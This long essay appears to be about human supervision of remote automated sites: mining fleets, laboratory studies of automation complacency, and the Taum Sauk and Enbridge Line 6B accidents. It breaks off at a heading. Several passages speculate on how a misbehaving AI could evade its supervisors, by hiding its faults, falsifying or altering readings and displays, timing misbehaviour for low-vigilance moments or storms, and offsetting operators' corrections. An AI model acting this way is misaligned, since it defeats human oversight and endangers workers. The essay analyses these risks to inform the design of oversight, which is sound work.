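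Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reported that Rio Tinto suspended the override but said it was confident that its signaling, AutoHaul and procedures were safe. The national accident investigator did not take up the case, but the rail regulator continued its inquiry, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

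If the union is right, Rio Tinto introduced the override as a safety measure after an earlier collision, and it was safe as long as trains had drivers. People also pick the wrong train when there is a driver. In November 2018 a crewed BHP ore train ran away after a rail gang sent to secure it had started putting handbrakes on a different train, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019). The train traveled more than 90 km before staff at BHP's remote center in Perth, 1,500 km away, deliberately derailed it, which they could do because they knew where it was. The mayday in 2024 presumably also came from someone who could see the two trains' positions. If the position data had been false, the six workers would probably have had no warning.

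### What gets lost between the pit and the control room

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that nobody at a driverless mine has all the information needed to understand what is happening. Situation awareness is spread across the controllers, the people in the pit and the machines, and depends on communication among them. A controller cannot see whether a road is wet, for example, so somebody at the mine has to report that it is before the controller can slow the trucks. Mining companies first put their control rooms at the mines but have increasingly moved them to distant centers, which makes communication harder.

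Rio Tinto is also trying out a driverless water cart, nicknamed Henry. It would keep one more person out of the way of the trucks, but the mine would lose someone who knows which roads have just been watered.

Controllers are often too busy to make good use of what they are told. Calls come in by radio and telephone and from people at their desks, and a worker in the pit cannot tell whether the controller is already dealing with someone else. A researcher who observed several control rooms saw controllers work six hours, and sometimes a full twelve-hour shift, without a break. They also had to write reports by hand on events the software had already recorded.

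The screens in vehicles can also distract drivers. One driver was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when the truck's headlights turned toward the vehicle. Another drove into a truck's lane while looking at a screen between the front seats, and the two vehicles stopped about 4 metres apart.

There is less evidence about which design changes help. In trials with remotely controlled bulldozers, better video improved performance more than anything else, while a seat that reproduced the machine's motion made no difference. One mine had its operators start with two semi-automated bulldozers and gradually work up to four. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also suggest using sound to tell a remote driller which mode the rig is in, because the same handset button does different things in different modes. These are sensible ideas, but they mostly help people understand accurate information.

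According to the rail regulator, ONRSR, Rio Tinto has been developing trackside transponders that make a driverless train sound its horn and flash its lights before it reaches a work site. The company also began studying cameras that could recognize people on the track, which a driver would do without being asked.

A drilling incident in 2018 shows how people at the mine can still help catch problems. Somebody had entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill, and it crossed a line of cones into an area where a crewed drill was working. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from the crewed drill. The controller's screen presumably showed the driverless drill inside its permitted area the whole time. If an AI had changed the boundary on purpose, the screen would have looked the same, and the cones and the workers would have exposed the change independently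 of the screen.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Rio Tinto has about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how high such a ratio can go, which they call the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can effectively control. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, defines the two quantities it depends on. Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below a chosen threshold, and interaction time is how long a person needs to raise its performance above that threshold again.

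fan-out ≈ (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

While one truck runs by itself, the controller can attend to others, one after another, until the first needs help again. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that each truck can run alone for 24 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The controller can help 24 other trucks in those 24 minutes, and so can handle 25 in all.

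| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Trucks per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads, simple problems | 24 min | 1 min | 25 |
| Each problem takes longer to understand | 24 min | 2 min | 13 |
| Wet roads, frequent stops | 4 min | 1 min | 5 |

Interaction time includes working out what the truck was doing, so a controller who has lost track of the pit can supervise far fewer trucks. The formula also leaves the controller no spare time, so it works only if the trucks need help one at a time. If each of the 25 trucks needed help for one minute in 25, at random, two or more would need it at the same moment about 26 percent of the time, even before counting queuing delays.

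Delays get much worse when the trucks have a problem in common. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that their work on robot teams assumes the robots perform independent tasks, but trucks at a mine share the same weather and the same network. In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in heavy rain. The weather changed so suddenly that BHP had not slowed the fleet, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. If 25 trucks on a wet road all need action at once and a controller spends one minute on each, the last truck waits 24 minutes. A single command to slow the whole fleet would avoid the queue, but somebody has to realize in time that the rain is heavy enough to require it.

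A network failure can stop several trucks and leave the controller unable to restart them remotely. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a case in which a communications trailer failed and two trucks stopped, as designed. Two operators went out to recover them manually. Other workers had switched off the light vehicles nearby, which removed the virtual bubbles that were holding the trucks. Both trucks moved forward, one as an operator was getting into the cab and the other as the second operator was about to board, but nobody was hurt.

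The formula has another weakness if an AI reports on its own work, because measuring neglect time depends on noticing when performance has dropped. A system that hid its problems would appear to run well for longer and to need less help. If its apparent neglect time rose from 24 minutes to 49, the formula would give 50 machines per controller instead of 25, and each machine would get half as much of that person's attention.

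## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A controller who directs 25 driverless trucks spends most of a shift watching machines that are working properly. Psychologists have recreated this kind of job in laboratories since the 1970s. They give people a simulated aircraft or process plant, let an automated system run part of it, and then make the system fail. The results largely support Bainbridge's warnings, but most participants were students, most experiments lasted a few hours, and the automation did not try to hide its failures.

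Researchers compare these systems by their degree of automation, which is how much of the work a machine does instead of a person. They usually split the work into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, when a tank's level gauge sticks, a system with a low degree of automation only displays the readings. A more automated one compares them and reports that the gauge has probably stuck, a still more automated one also recommends closing the inlet valve, and the most automated one closes the valve itself. Much of the equipment at an unstaffed site has this highest degree of automation because nobody is there to turn a valve.

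### Taking over from a failed system

Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a navigation task to measure how much worse people perform after being out of the loop. Participants planned with the help of an expert system (a program that recommends decisions), then had to continue alone when it failed. They decided more slowly after the failure, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the greatest loss occurred in the group whose expert system needed only their consent to act.

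Endsley and Kiris thought passivity was the most likely cause. Someone who works out a route has to think about where everything is, while someone who approves a route can skip most of that. When the expert system fails, the person who was approving routes has to do that thinking from scratch.

Later work suggested that the effects of automation depend on which part of the job the machine takes over. Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people on a dynamic control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the computer worked, participants benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Having the computer choose between options reduced workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

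These experiments mainly measure how well people take over once they have to, but at a remote operations center, someone first has to realize that taking over is necessary.

### Failing to notice a failure

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested whether people notice when a monitoring system misses a malfunction. In a flight simulation, twenty-four adults steered with a joystick and managed fuel while a computer monitored four dials for malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had sixteen malfunctions. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and only the dial's needle showed the fault. The participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key.

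For one group, the computer caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or nine. For the other group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The second group soon caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while the first group's detection rate stayed low for ten blocks. The experimenters then switched off the computer's monitoring for the last 20 minutes. The first group improved but still did worse than the second.

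Whether the constant rate was high or low made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes were about as bad at catching them as people whose computer missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a system that always behaves the same way, then stop revising that opinion. If they are right, a steady rate of small mistakes by an AI system would not necessarily keep its supervisors alert.

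*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal version, covers 40 participants. The difference between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, and they then detected failures very efficiently. The word "complacency" is therefore a little unfair to them. In the 1992 experiment, they were told to concentrate on steering and fuel and also to catch whatever the computer missed, and they did the first at the expense of the second. Controllers who answer radio calls and write reports while supervising a fleet have to divide their attention in much the same way.

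Two failures every ten minutes is far more than would be acceptable in any real plant. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a more realistic system that failed only once. People were less likely to catch the failure late in a session than early, at least when the monitoring was demanding. Psychologists call this fading of attention the vigilance decrement, and they have since observed it in semi-automated train driving, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions. It differs from complacency in that people can lose vigilance even when they have nothing else to do.

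### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

Experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the closest laboratory equivalent of a remotely run plant. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Valves could jam or leak, and sensors could fail. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part of the system by hand during the one-minute repair.

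Three groups of 14 students each had an automated aid. The simplest version gave a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated one carried them out once the student confirmed. The remaining 14 students worked without an aid. All the students had spent several hours learning the system, and the experimenters had warned those with an aid that it could be wrong and that they should check its diagnoses.

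While the aid worked, the students using it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91 percent for those without it. Students with the most automated version took 21 seconds to identify a fault, while the other two aided groups took 28. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid made an error. Eighteen of the 42 students using it accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

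Of those 18 students, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit. Manzey and colleagues called this failure to notice the error despite opening the readings "looking-but-not-seeing", and ran a second experiment to find out whether it was real.

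This time 88 students used the most automated version of the diagnostic aid, and the experimenters questioned them immediately after they had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. Eleven had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the actual flow was much lower. The fifth had understood that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

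A company could not prove that its operators supervise an AI system properly just by logging which screens they open. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis would have passed that test.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of the 14 with the simplest aid accepted it, as did seven with the middle version and five with the most automated one. But the degree of automation did affect how students checked. To confirm the most complicated faults, they had to adjust the system and watch how it responded, and the group whose aid carried out the repairs often skipped that step. These students still looked at the readings but had got out of the habit of using the controls.

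Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar errors, in which 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. They also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Compared with having no aid, the pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid but did worse with an inaccurate one, especially if it also recommended what to do. They followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's behavior that it was wrong. Remote operators cannot feel the machine, so they would have one fewer reason to doubt the advice.

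### The lumberjack effect

Human factors researchers call the pattern in which more automation gives better results until it fails and worse results afterward the "lumberjack effect", because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of existing studies. The quoted phrase appears in their later reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

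The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems from least to most automated and the results from worst to best. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way.

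| Measure | Experiments | Rose with automation | No clear effect | Fell with automation | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | .509 |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −.294 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −.242 |

The first three averages are statistically distinguishable from zero, although the one for situation awareness only barely is. The evidence that automation helps is stronger than the evidence that it harms, as expected, because aids are installed to help in ordinary conditions.

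The life-support experiment illustrates the calculation. Its three aids can be compared in three pairs. When the students went back to manual control, the groups that had used the two less automated aids performed about equally well, so that pair is a tie. The group that had used the most automated aid did worse than each of the others, so in the other two pairs, more automation went with worse performance.

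tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs untied on automation × pairs untied on performance)

tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −.816

Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this effect as weak, although a tau of −.816 looks very strong. Most students got better at controlling the system between the first block and the last, while those with the most automated aid got slightly worse. Tau would have been the same if their decline had been ten times as large, because it uses only ranks, not the size of the differences. An average tau of −.337 therefore means that, within experiments, more automation tended to go with worse performance after a failure. It does not mean that performance falls by a third or that operators miss a third of failures.

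The ranks in the meta-analysis also counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a real effect in a small experiment could count as no effect. The meta-analysis used ranks despite these drawbacks because few of the original studies had reported how large their effects were.

They also looked for conditions that made the harm worse, and singled out the step from automation that analyzes information to automation that chooses actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that step, tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for the return to manual control. Their explanation resembles Endsley and Kiris's. People remember things better when they have produced them themselves, so operators who choose their own actions know more about the state of the plant when the automation fails than operators who read a recommendation.

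The explanation is plausible, but the −.90 is based on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured the return to manual control, and both came from the same Berlin group. In one of them, the life-support experiment, students' performance suffered only when the aid carried out actions as well as recommending them. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 results are consistent with this. The experiment with pilots supports the original claim, since wrong recommendations misled them more than wrong information about the ice did, but that result concerns following bad advice, not taking over afterward.

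For most unstaffed sites it hardly matters which step does the damage, because their automation has already passed both.

### The nuclear crews who showed no trade-off

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results applied to professionals, based on research at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which ran simulated nuclear control rooms. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they reported an experiment in which licensed operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator while a computer did varying amounts of the work. Situation awareness rose as the degree of automation increased. Neither workload nor performance during failures changed in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

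Jamieson and Skraaning had other reasons for doubt. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they presented reanalyses of four Halden studies. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators, who had never used a system like it, had to step in when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, videos and interviews for moments when crews were out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

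Jamieson and Skraaning went back to the six realistic scenarios used in a 1998 study and tried to confirm, from records of what the automatic devices had done, which scenarios were more automated. Depending on what they counted, they could justify almost any answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the meta-analysis to a real plant. A power station has hundreds of automatic devices and no obvious way to combine them into one overall level of automation, whereas an experimenter can design three aids that differ in one respect.

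The remaining two studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a procedure the computer carried out. In one, automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect failure handling, situation awareness or workload. The other seems to be the experiment that the researchers published in 2019. Contrary to their own view, the crews' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack effect. The slides mark this result as support for the model.

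Wickens and colleagues emphasized those ratings in their 2020 reply and raised four other objections. The first was that the lumberjack effect describes what happens when the aid itself fails. In the Halden experiment, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system did not close, but the computer that guided the crew through the procedure kept working. A more automated aid that works could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve.

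They also objected to the test of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various measurements were. An experienced operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails. Only eight crews took part. In the second life-support experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.4 percent for the others. Among eight crews, that difference would amount to about one crew.

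Endsley later supported the same side, but she considered the Halden valve failure a fair one to study, because many real accidents begin with a broken part or a bad sensor reading that the automation cannot handle. She added that crews who had dealt with one stuck valve would have been expecting trouble in the later scenarios, and that the awareness questions came at the end, when the operators could have already worked out what had happened. The crews also had no competing tasks and perhaps had an unusually clear display.

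For evidence from outside the laboratory, Endsley cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58 percent of which involved loss of situation awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that the problem affects experienced pilots, but not how often, because flights on which the crew noticed what was wrong in time don't lead to accident reports.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that those who predict an effect bear the burden of proof. Endsley answers that the prediction is about probabilities, so a few experiments that fail to find the effect do not refute it. Both positions are reasonable, and Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex workplaces.

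The objection about the valve matters most for AI misbehavior. The Halden crews had a reliable assistant and a faulty plant, and the results suggest that professionals in that position may do perfectly well with a lot of automation. When an AI system misbehaves, the assistant itself is faulty, and there may be nothing else wrong with the plant. The experiments in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis are better evidence for that case, even though their participants were mostly students.

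### Practice, manual control and better displays

The best-supported remedy is to let people see the automation fail. In the second life-support experiment, half of the 88 students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them encountered one at the end. Two of the 44 who had seen the aid fail earlier accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Those who had seen the early failure also checked more of the necessary readings in between, 97 percent compared with 92 percent. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Manzey and colleagues suggest exposing operators to such failures in training. However, their sessions lasted two hours at most, and an operator may go years between failures.

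The experiment with changing reliability suggests a similar conclusion. Although no plant would buy a system that becomes less reliable every ten minutes, a company could have its engineers occasionally plant false readings to see whether anyone notices.

Bainbridge wanted operators to spend part of every shift in manual control. Parasuraman and colleagues tested something like this in 1992 with another 24 people, who did a task by hand for ten minutes, then left it to the computer for ten, and repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task made the others easier, at least until the participants had practiced, and nobody showed a lasting loss of performance on resuming manual control. This is encouraging, but no group left the task to the computer for hours at a time, so the experiment does not show that the frequent handovers prevented a loss. The participants also did not supervise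 closely during the automated periods. Afterward they could report only half of the small errors the computer had made in steering and a quarter of those it had made in managing fuel.

Forcing people to wait may also help. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with an earlier version of the life-support task, the most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators used that time to check the aid's diagnoses, and later did better at manual control than those with a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues caution that the result is hard to interpret because the groups had worked under different time pressure.

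Endsley cites several experiments in which the out-of-the-loop problem shrank or disappeared when displays showed what the automation was doing and why. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display mattered, but it had too few experiments to detect a difference reliably. A display of an AI system's reasoning helps only if it shows the reasoning that the system acted on.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a basic control room. A second had an alarm system that filtered out unimportant alarms, a third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and a fourth had all of that plus an AI system. The AI detected faults early, explained what they could lead to, and listed the steps to take.

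In the two easier scenarios, the pressure in a methanol tank began to fall, and participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those with only the filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. In the hardest scenario, a cooling failure threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The AI did not significantly reduce errors or improve outcomes there, although filtering the alarms did reduce errors compared with the basic control room. The AI therefore helped least in the kind of emergency in which people most need help. As at Halden, the plant's equipment failed rather than the AI, so the experiment does not show whether the participants would have noticed a mistake by the AI.

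Another idea is to monitor the supervisor with sensors. For *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025; the second author is Tristan Endsley, not Mica) used sensors to record brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat in 31 people as they worked on a flight simulation. Every two minutes or so, the simulation stopped and the screen went blank while the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions about the situation. The researchers then tried to predict from the sensor data how accurate the answers were, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

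Their models scored .36 for situation awareness overall, .14 for perception, .26 for projection and .00 for comprehension. Comprehension could have exposed the frozen reading at Buncefield. A system of this kind might one day warn a control room that an operator has stopped paying attention, but based on these results, it could not detect whether an attentive operator had understood the situation.

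### What the participants could have seen

In all of these experiments, people had some way to find out that something was wrong.

| Experiment | What failed | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 | The computer missed a malfunction | A needle away from the middle of its dial |
| Manzey and colleagues | The aid gave a wrong diagnosis | Tank levels, flows and history graphs |
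| Sarter and Schroeder's pilots | The aid gave wrong information or advice about ice | The feel of the aircraft |
| *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* | A relief valve stayed open | The plant's instruments |
| Amazu and colleagues | Pressure control, nitrogen supply or cooling | Alarms and process readings |

The experimenters wanted to know whether people would use accurate information, so they made it available. Participants missed failures because of lapses in attention, which training and better displays can reduce. Paying more attention would not help an operator whose AI system had altered the readings so that they all agreed.

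An AI system could also choose when to misbehave, whereas the failures in the experiments happened at scripted times. To avoid notice, it could wait until late in a quiet shift, when vigilance is low, or until a storm had given the controllers 25 trucks to deal with at once. It could also behave well for months beforehand. The second life-support experiment offers a little reassurance about that. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept a wrong one than students who had seen five, but the two groups' experience with the system differed by only an hour and a half.

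Practice with failures would still be useful if the exercises included false readings and gave operators an independent channel to check them against. Otherwise the training would teach people to check the screens more carefully, even though the AI might have altered them. Three of the students in the second life-support experiment remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. If the aid could have changed that display, it could have shown a normal flow to all 88 students, including the 77 who caught the error.

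## Taum Sauk and Enbridge Line 6B: remote operators with a false picture

Outside the laboratory, operators' screens may be wrong. In December 2005, remote operators of the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri pumped water over the wall of a reservoir because its level sensors were reading about four feet low. In July 2010, instruments on an oil pipeline at Marshall, Michigan, correctly indicated a rupture within seconds, but controllers explained the alarms away for more than 17 hours. Both accidents began as malfunctions. Intruders have fed operators false readings at other plants, but nobody did so in these two cases.

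### How the sensors at Taum Sauk came to read low

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water from a lower reservoir to an upper one, usually at night. When demand for electricity rises, the water runs back down through the same machines and generates power. The upper reservoir stood on the flattened top of a mountain, inside a ring of piled rock 6,562 feet around, with a ten-foot concrete wall along its crest. It had no spillway, so if the pumps ran too long, the water would go over the wall.

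Taum Sauk's owner, AmerenUE, controlled the pumps from Bagnell Dam, another of its sites, on instructions from a dispatcher in St. Louis. St. Louis Public Radio (2007) reported that no staff were at Taum Sauk on the night of the accident, and that people had raised concerns about staffing there in 1963, the year the plant opened.

*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent engineering panel's report for the US energy regulator, traced the false readings to a repair. The reservoir leaked, so in autumn 2004 Ameren lined it with a plastic membrane and replaced the level instruments. Three new pressure sensors hung in a plastic pipe that ran down the sloping inner face of the reservoir. Bolting the pipe to the concrete would have pierced the new liner, so the installers attached the pipe to steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom.

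A pressure sensor does not measure the water level directly. It measures the pressure of the water above it, which software converts into a depth and adds to the sensor's own elevation:

reported level = assumed elevation of the sensor + depth of water above it

The design put the sensors at an elevation of 1,500 feet. But the flow from the pumps bent the pipe sideways, and because the sensors' cables were fixed at the top of the wall, the bend pulled the sensors upward. If the water stands at 1,596 feet and a sensor has risen four feet, the sensor has 92 feet of water above it instead of 96. The software then reports a level of 1,592 feet, even if the sensor is working perfectly.

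The control rooms displayed the average of the sensors' readings. Averaging reduces errors that differ between sensors, but these sensors hung in the same pipe and moved together.

Operators started one pump at 10:33 p.m. on 13 December and a second at 11:13. Soon afterward, the water-level reading stayed flat for about 12 minutes, although two pumps should have raised the water by about two feet in that time. According to Hendron and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that the sensors were rising as fast as the water. One pump stopped automatically at 4:39 a.m. At 5:15, following instructions from St. Louis, an operator at Bagnell Dam shut down the other by hand just before it would have stopped automatically. The display showed 1,593.7 feet, more than three feet below the lowest part of the wall, but water had probably been running over the wall for about eight minutes.

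The embankment gave way at almost the same moment, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain, wrecked a state park and seriously injured the park superintendent's family.

The operators' display was now fairly accurate. The water level it showed fell by more than 80 feet between 5:16 and 5:35, although neither generator was running. At 5:38 the operator logged that several indications were "not reading normal", and two minutes later reported the unusual readings to the plant's superintendent. The operator's words suggest that they suspected faulty instruments, which would have been a reasonable first guess when the reservoir appeared to have emptied. At 5:41 the county's emergency dispatcher received a call about water on the highway.

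### Why the backup probes did not stop the pumps

Ameren also had a backup that did not depend on the pressure sensors. Two metal probes hung near the top of the reservoir, and each completed an electrical circuit when water touched it. In the original design, the probes hung at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either one could stop the pumps.

The protection then weakened in small steps. On 30 November 2004, a probe stopped a pump while the display showed only 1,595 feet. The next day, an engineering consultant added a one-minute delay to prevent such stops, and mentioned in an email having also gone to raise the probes. In February 2005, the consultant changed the software so that the pumps would stop only if both probes were wet. The stated reason was to match a similar change to the probes at the bottom of the reservoir. By the end of September, the probes were seven and four inches below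 the top of the wall. Hendron and colleagues found no document or witness to explain when or why someone had moved them there.

They would still have worked if the wall had been level. But the rock beneath it had settled unevenly, by one to two feet since the 1960s, and 33 of the wall's panels were now lower than the upper probe.

| | Elevation in feet |
|---|---|
| Display when the operator stopped the last pump | 1,593.7 |
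| Automatic shutoff of the last pump, going by the display | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower probe | about 1,597.4 |
| Upper probe | about 1,597.7 |
| Highest actual water level | probably no more than 1,597.7 |
| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1,598.0 |

Water would already have been pouring over the wall elsewhere before it could reach both probes. *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff at FERC, the energy regulator, reached the same conclusion. The panel had the probes tested after the accident, and they worked in clear and muddy water, at various temperatures and with ice on them.

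*Regulators reopen Taum Sauk investigation* (Leonard, 2007) reports that Missouri's utility regulator reopened its investigation in 2007 after learning that Ameren had readjusted the safety gauges before the accident and removed them right after it. The removal makes it harder to find out who moved the probes, but it casts less doubt on where they were, because an internal email from October 2005 gives the same distances of seven and four inches.

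Engineers install backups because two independent devices seldom fail together. If each device fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times. But if one in ten of each device's failures has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 1,000 times, nearly always because of the shared cause. A third device vulnerable to the same cause would barely help.

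The three pressure sensors shared an obvious cause of failure, the loose pipe. The backup probes worked on a different principle and the loose pipe did not disable them, but they and the main system both depended on the same mistake about the wall's height. Each had a limit that needed to be set safely below the wall's lowest point, and Hendron and colleagues concluded that the people making key decisions did not know that height to within a foot. Ameren's own field notes from 6 November 2004 gave it as 1,596.99 feet.

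A gauge in the power station could have exposed the error. It measured the pressure in the tunnel that brought water down from the reservoir, which also indicated the reservoir's level when the water was still. In early 2005, the gauge and the reservoir sensors agreed closely. On the morning of 13 December, a day before the collapse, the gauge indicated 1,595.9 feet while the sensors indicated 1,591.7. With an error that large, the last automatic shutoff would not have operated until the water reached 1,598.2 feet, more than a foot above the lowest part of the wall.

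Apparently nobody compared the gauge with the sensors. The gauge was less precise and useless for this comparison while the pumps were running, so Ameren had reason not to rely on it for control. But it would have been precise enough to reveal a four-foot error, and software could have made the comparison every time the machines stopped.

### What people at the reservoir had noticed

On 25 September 2005, as the remains of Hurricane Rita passed over Missouri, workers at Taum Sauk saw water coming over the reservoir wall. An email two days later described the overflow as "Niagara Falls". Ameren began generating power to lower the water level. FERC attributed the overflow to wind-driven waves on a reservoir that was already within 0.4 feet of the top.

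Two days after the storm, the plant's superintendent drove up with a colleague on a calm morning, when the display showed 1,596 feet. They noticed wet patches on the wall, climbed onto their vehicle to look over it, and were surprised to find the water within four inches of the top. They took one sensor out of the average and added 0.4 feet to the readings of the other two. (The superintendent's email describes the discarded sensor as reading a foot higher than the others, but removing it raised the average, so it had presumably been reading low.)

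In early October, staff found that the pipe had come loose and bent, and realized that this made the readings too low. Ameren lowered the automatic shutoff by two feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal email. The person who emailed the probes' positions also pointed out that the lower probe should have detected the high water on 27 September, and offered to lower both probes, but thought that their height kept waves from stopping the pumps needlessly. A diver advised that the pipe could be straightened if Ameren made a new system to hold it down. The materials were ready by 23 November, but Ameren had trouble booking a diver, and the dam failed three weeks later.

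People had discovered the fault ten weeks before the accident. They then allowed for an error of two feet, but the pipe kept moving and the error grew to about four. Regular looks over the wall would have caught this, but Hendron and colleagues found that visual checks were "almost non-existent". It is unclear how much the operators at Bagnell Dam knew. Nearly all the operators the panel interviewed said they had never seen anything unusual on their graphs of the water level.

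If an AI system had been running the pumps and deliberately reporting a low level, the superintendent could have found the discrepancy in the same way, because software cannot alter a waterline on concrete. But staff would probably have blamed the sensors, added a correction and kept operating the plant. At Taum Sauk the sensors were at fault, and staff still underestimated the problem. A correction of 0.4 feet would be even less useful against an AI system that could adjust the reported level again to offset it.

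### The rupture of Line 6B

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Its owner, the Canadian company Enbridge, controlled it from Edmonton, Alberta. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the fullest account of the line's 2010 rupture in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Cracks had grown in corroded steel beneath the pipe's protective tape, and on Sunday, 25 July, the pipe split open along 6 feet 8 inches of its length in a wetland at Marshall. The rupture happened in the last minute of a planned shutdown, so the operator was expecting the pressure to change.

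| Eastern time | What happened | How Edmonton interpreted or handled it |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures, and three alarms appear almost at once | Effects of the shutdown |
| By 6:03 p.m. | The leak-detection system raises its most serious alarm | A vapor gap in the pipe |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell | The call does not reach Edmonton |
| 4:04 to about 5:03 a.m. | The operator restarts the line, and the pressure barely rises | A large vapor gap |
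| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | The operator restarts it again, with the same result | A vapor gap, though the operator has doubts |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks whether to send someone to walk along the line | The regional manager thinks it unnecessary and agrees to a third restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker reports oil in a creek | Controllers begin closing valves within about a minute |

The rupture went undetected for 17 hours and 19 minutes. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, and Enbridge pumped 683,000 of those gallons, or 81 percent, into the broken pipe during the two restarts. The oil spread into a creek and the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB published its report.

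### Why the controllers believed in a vapor gap

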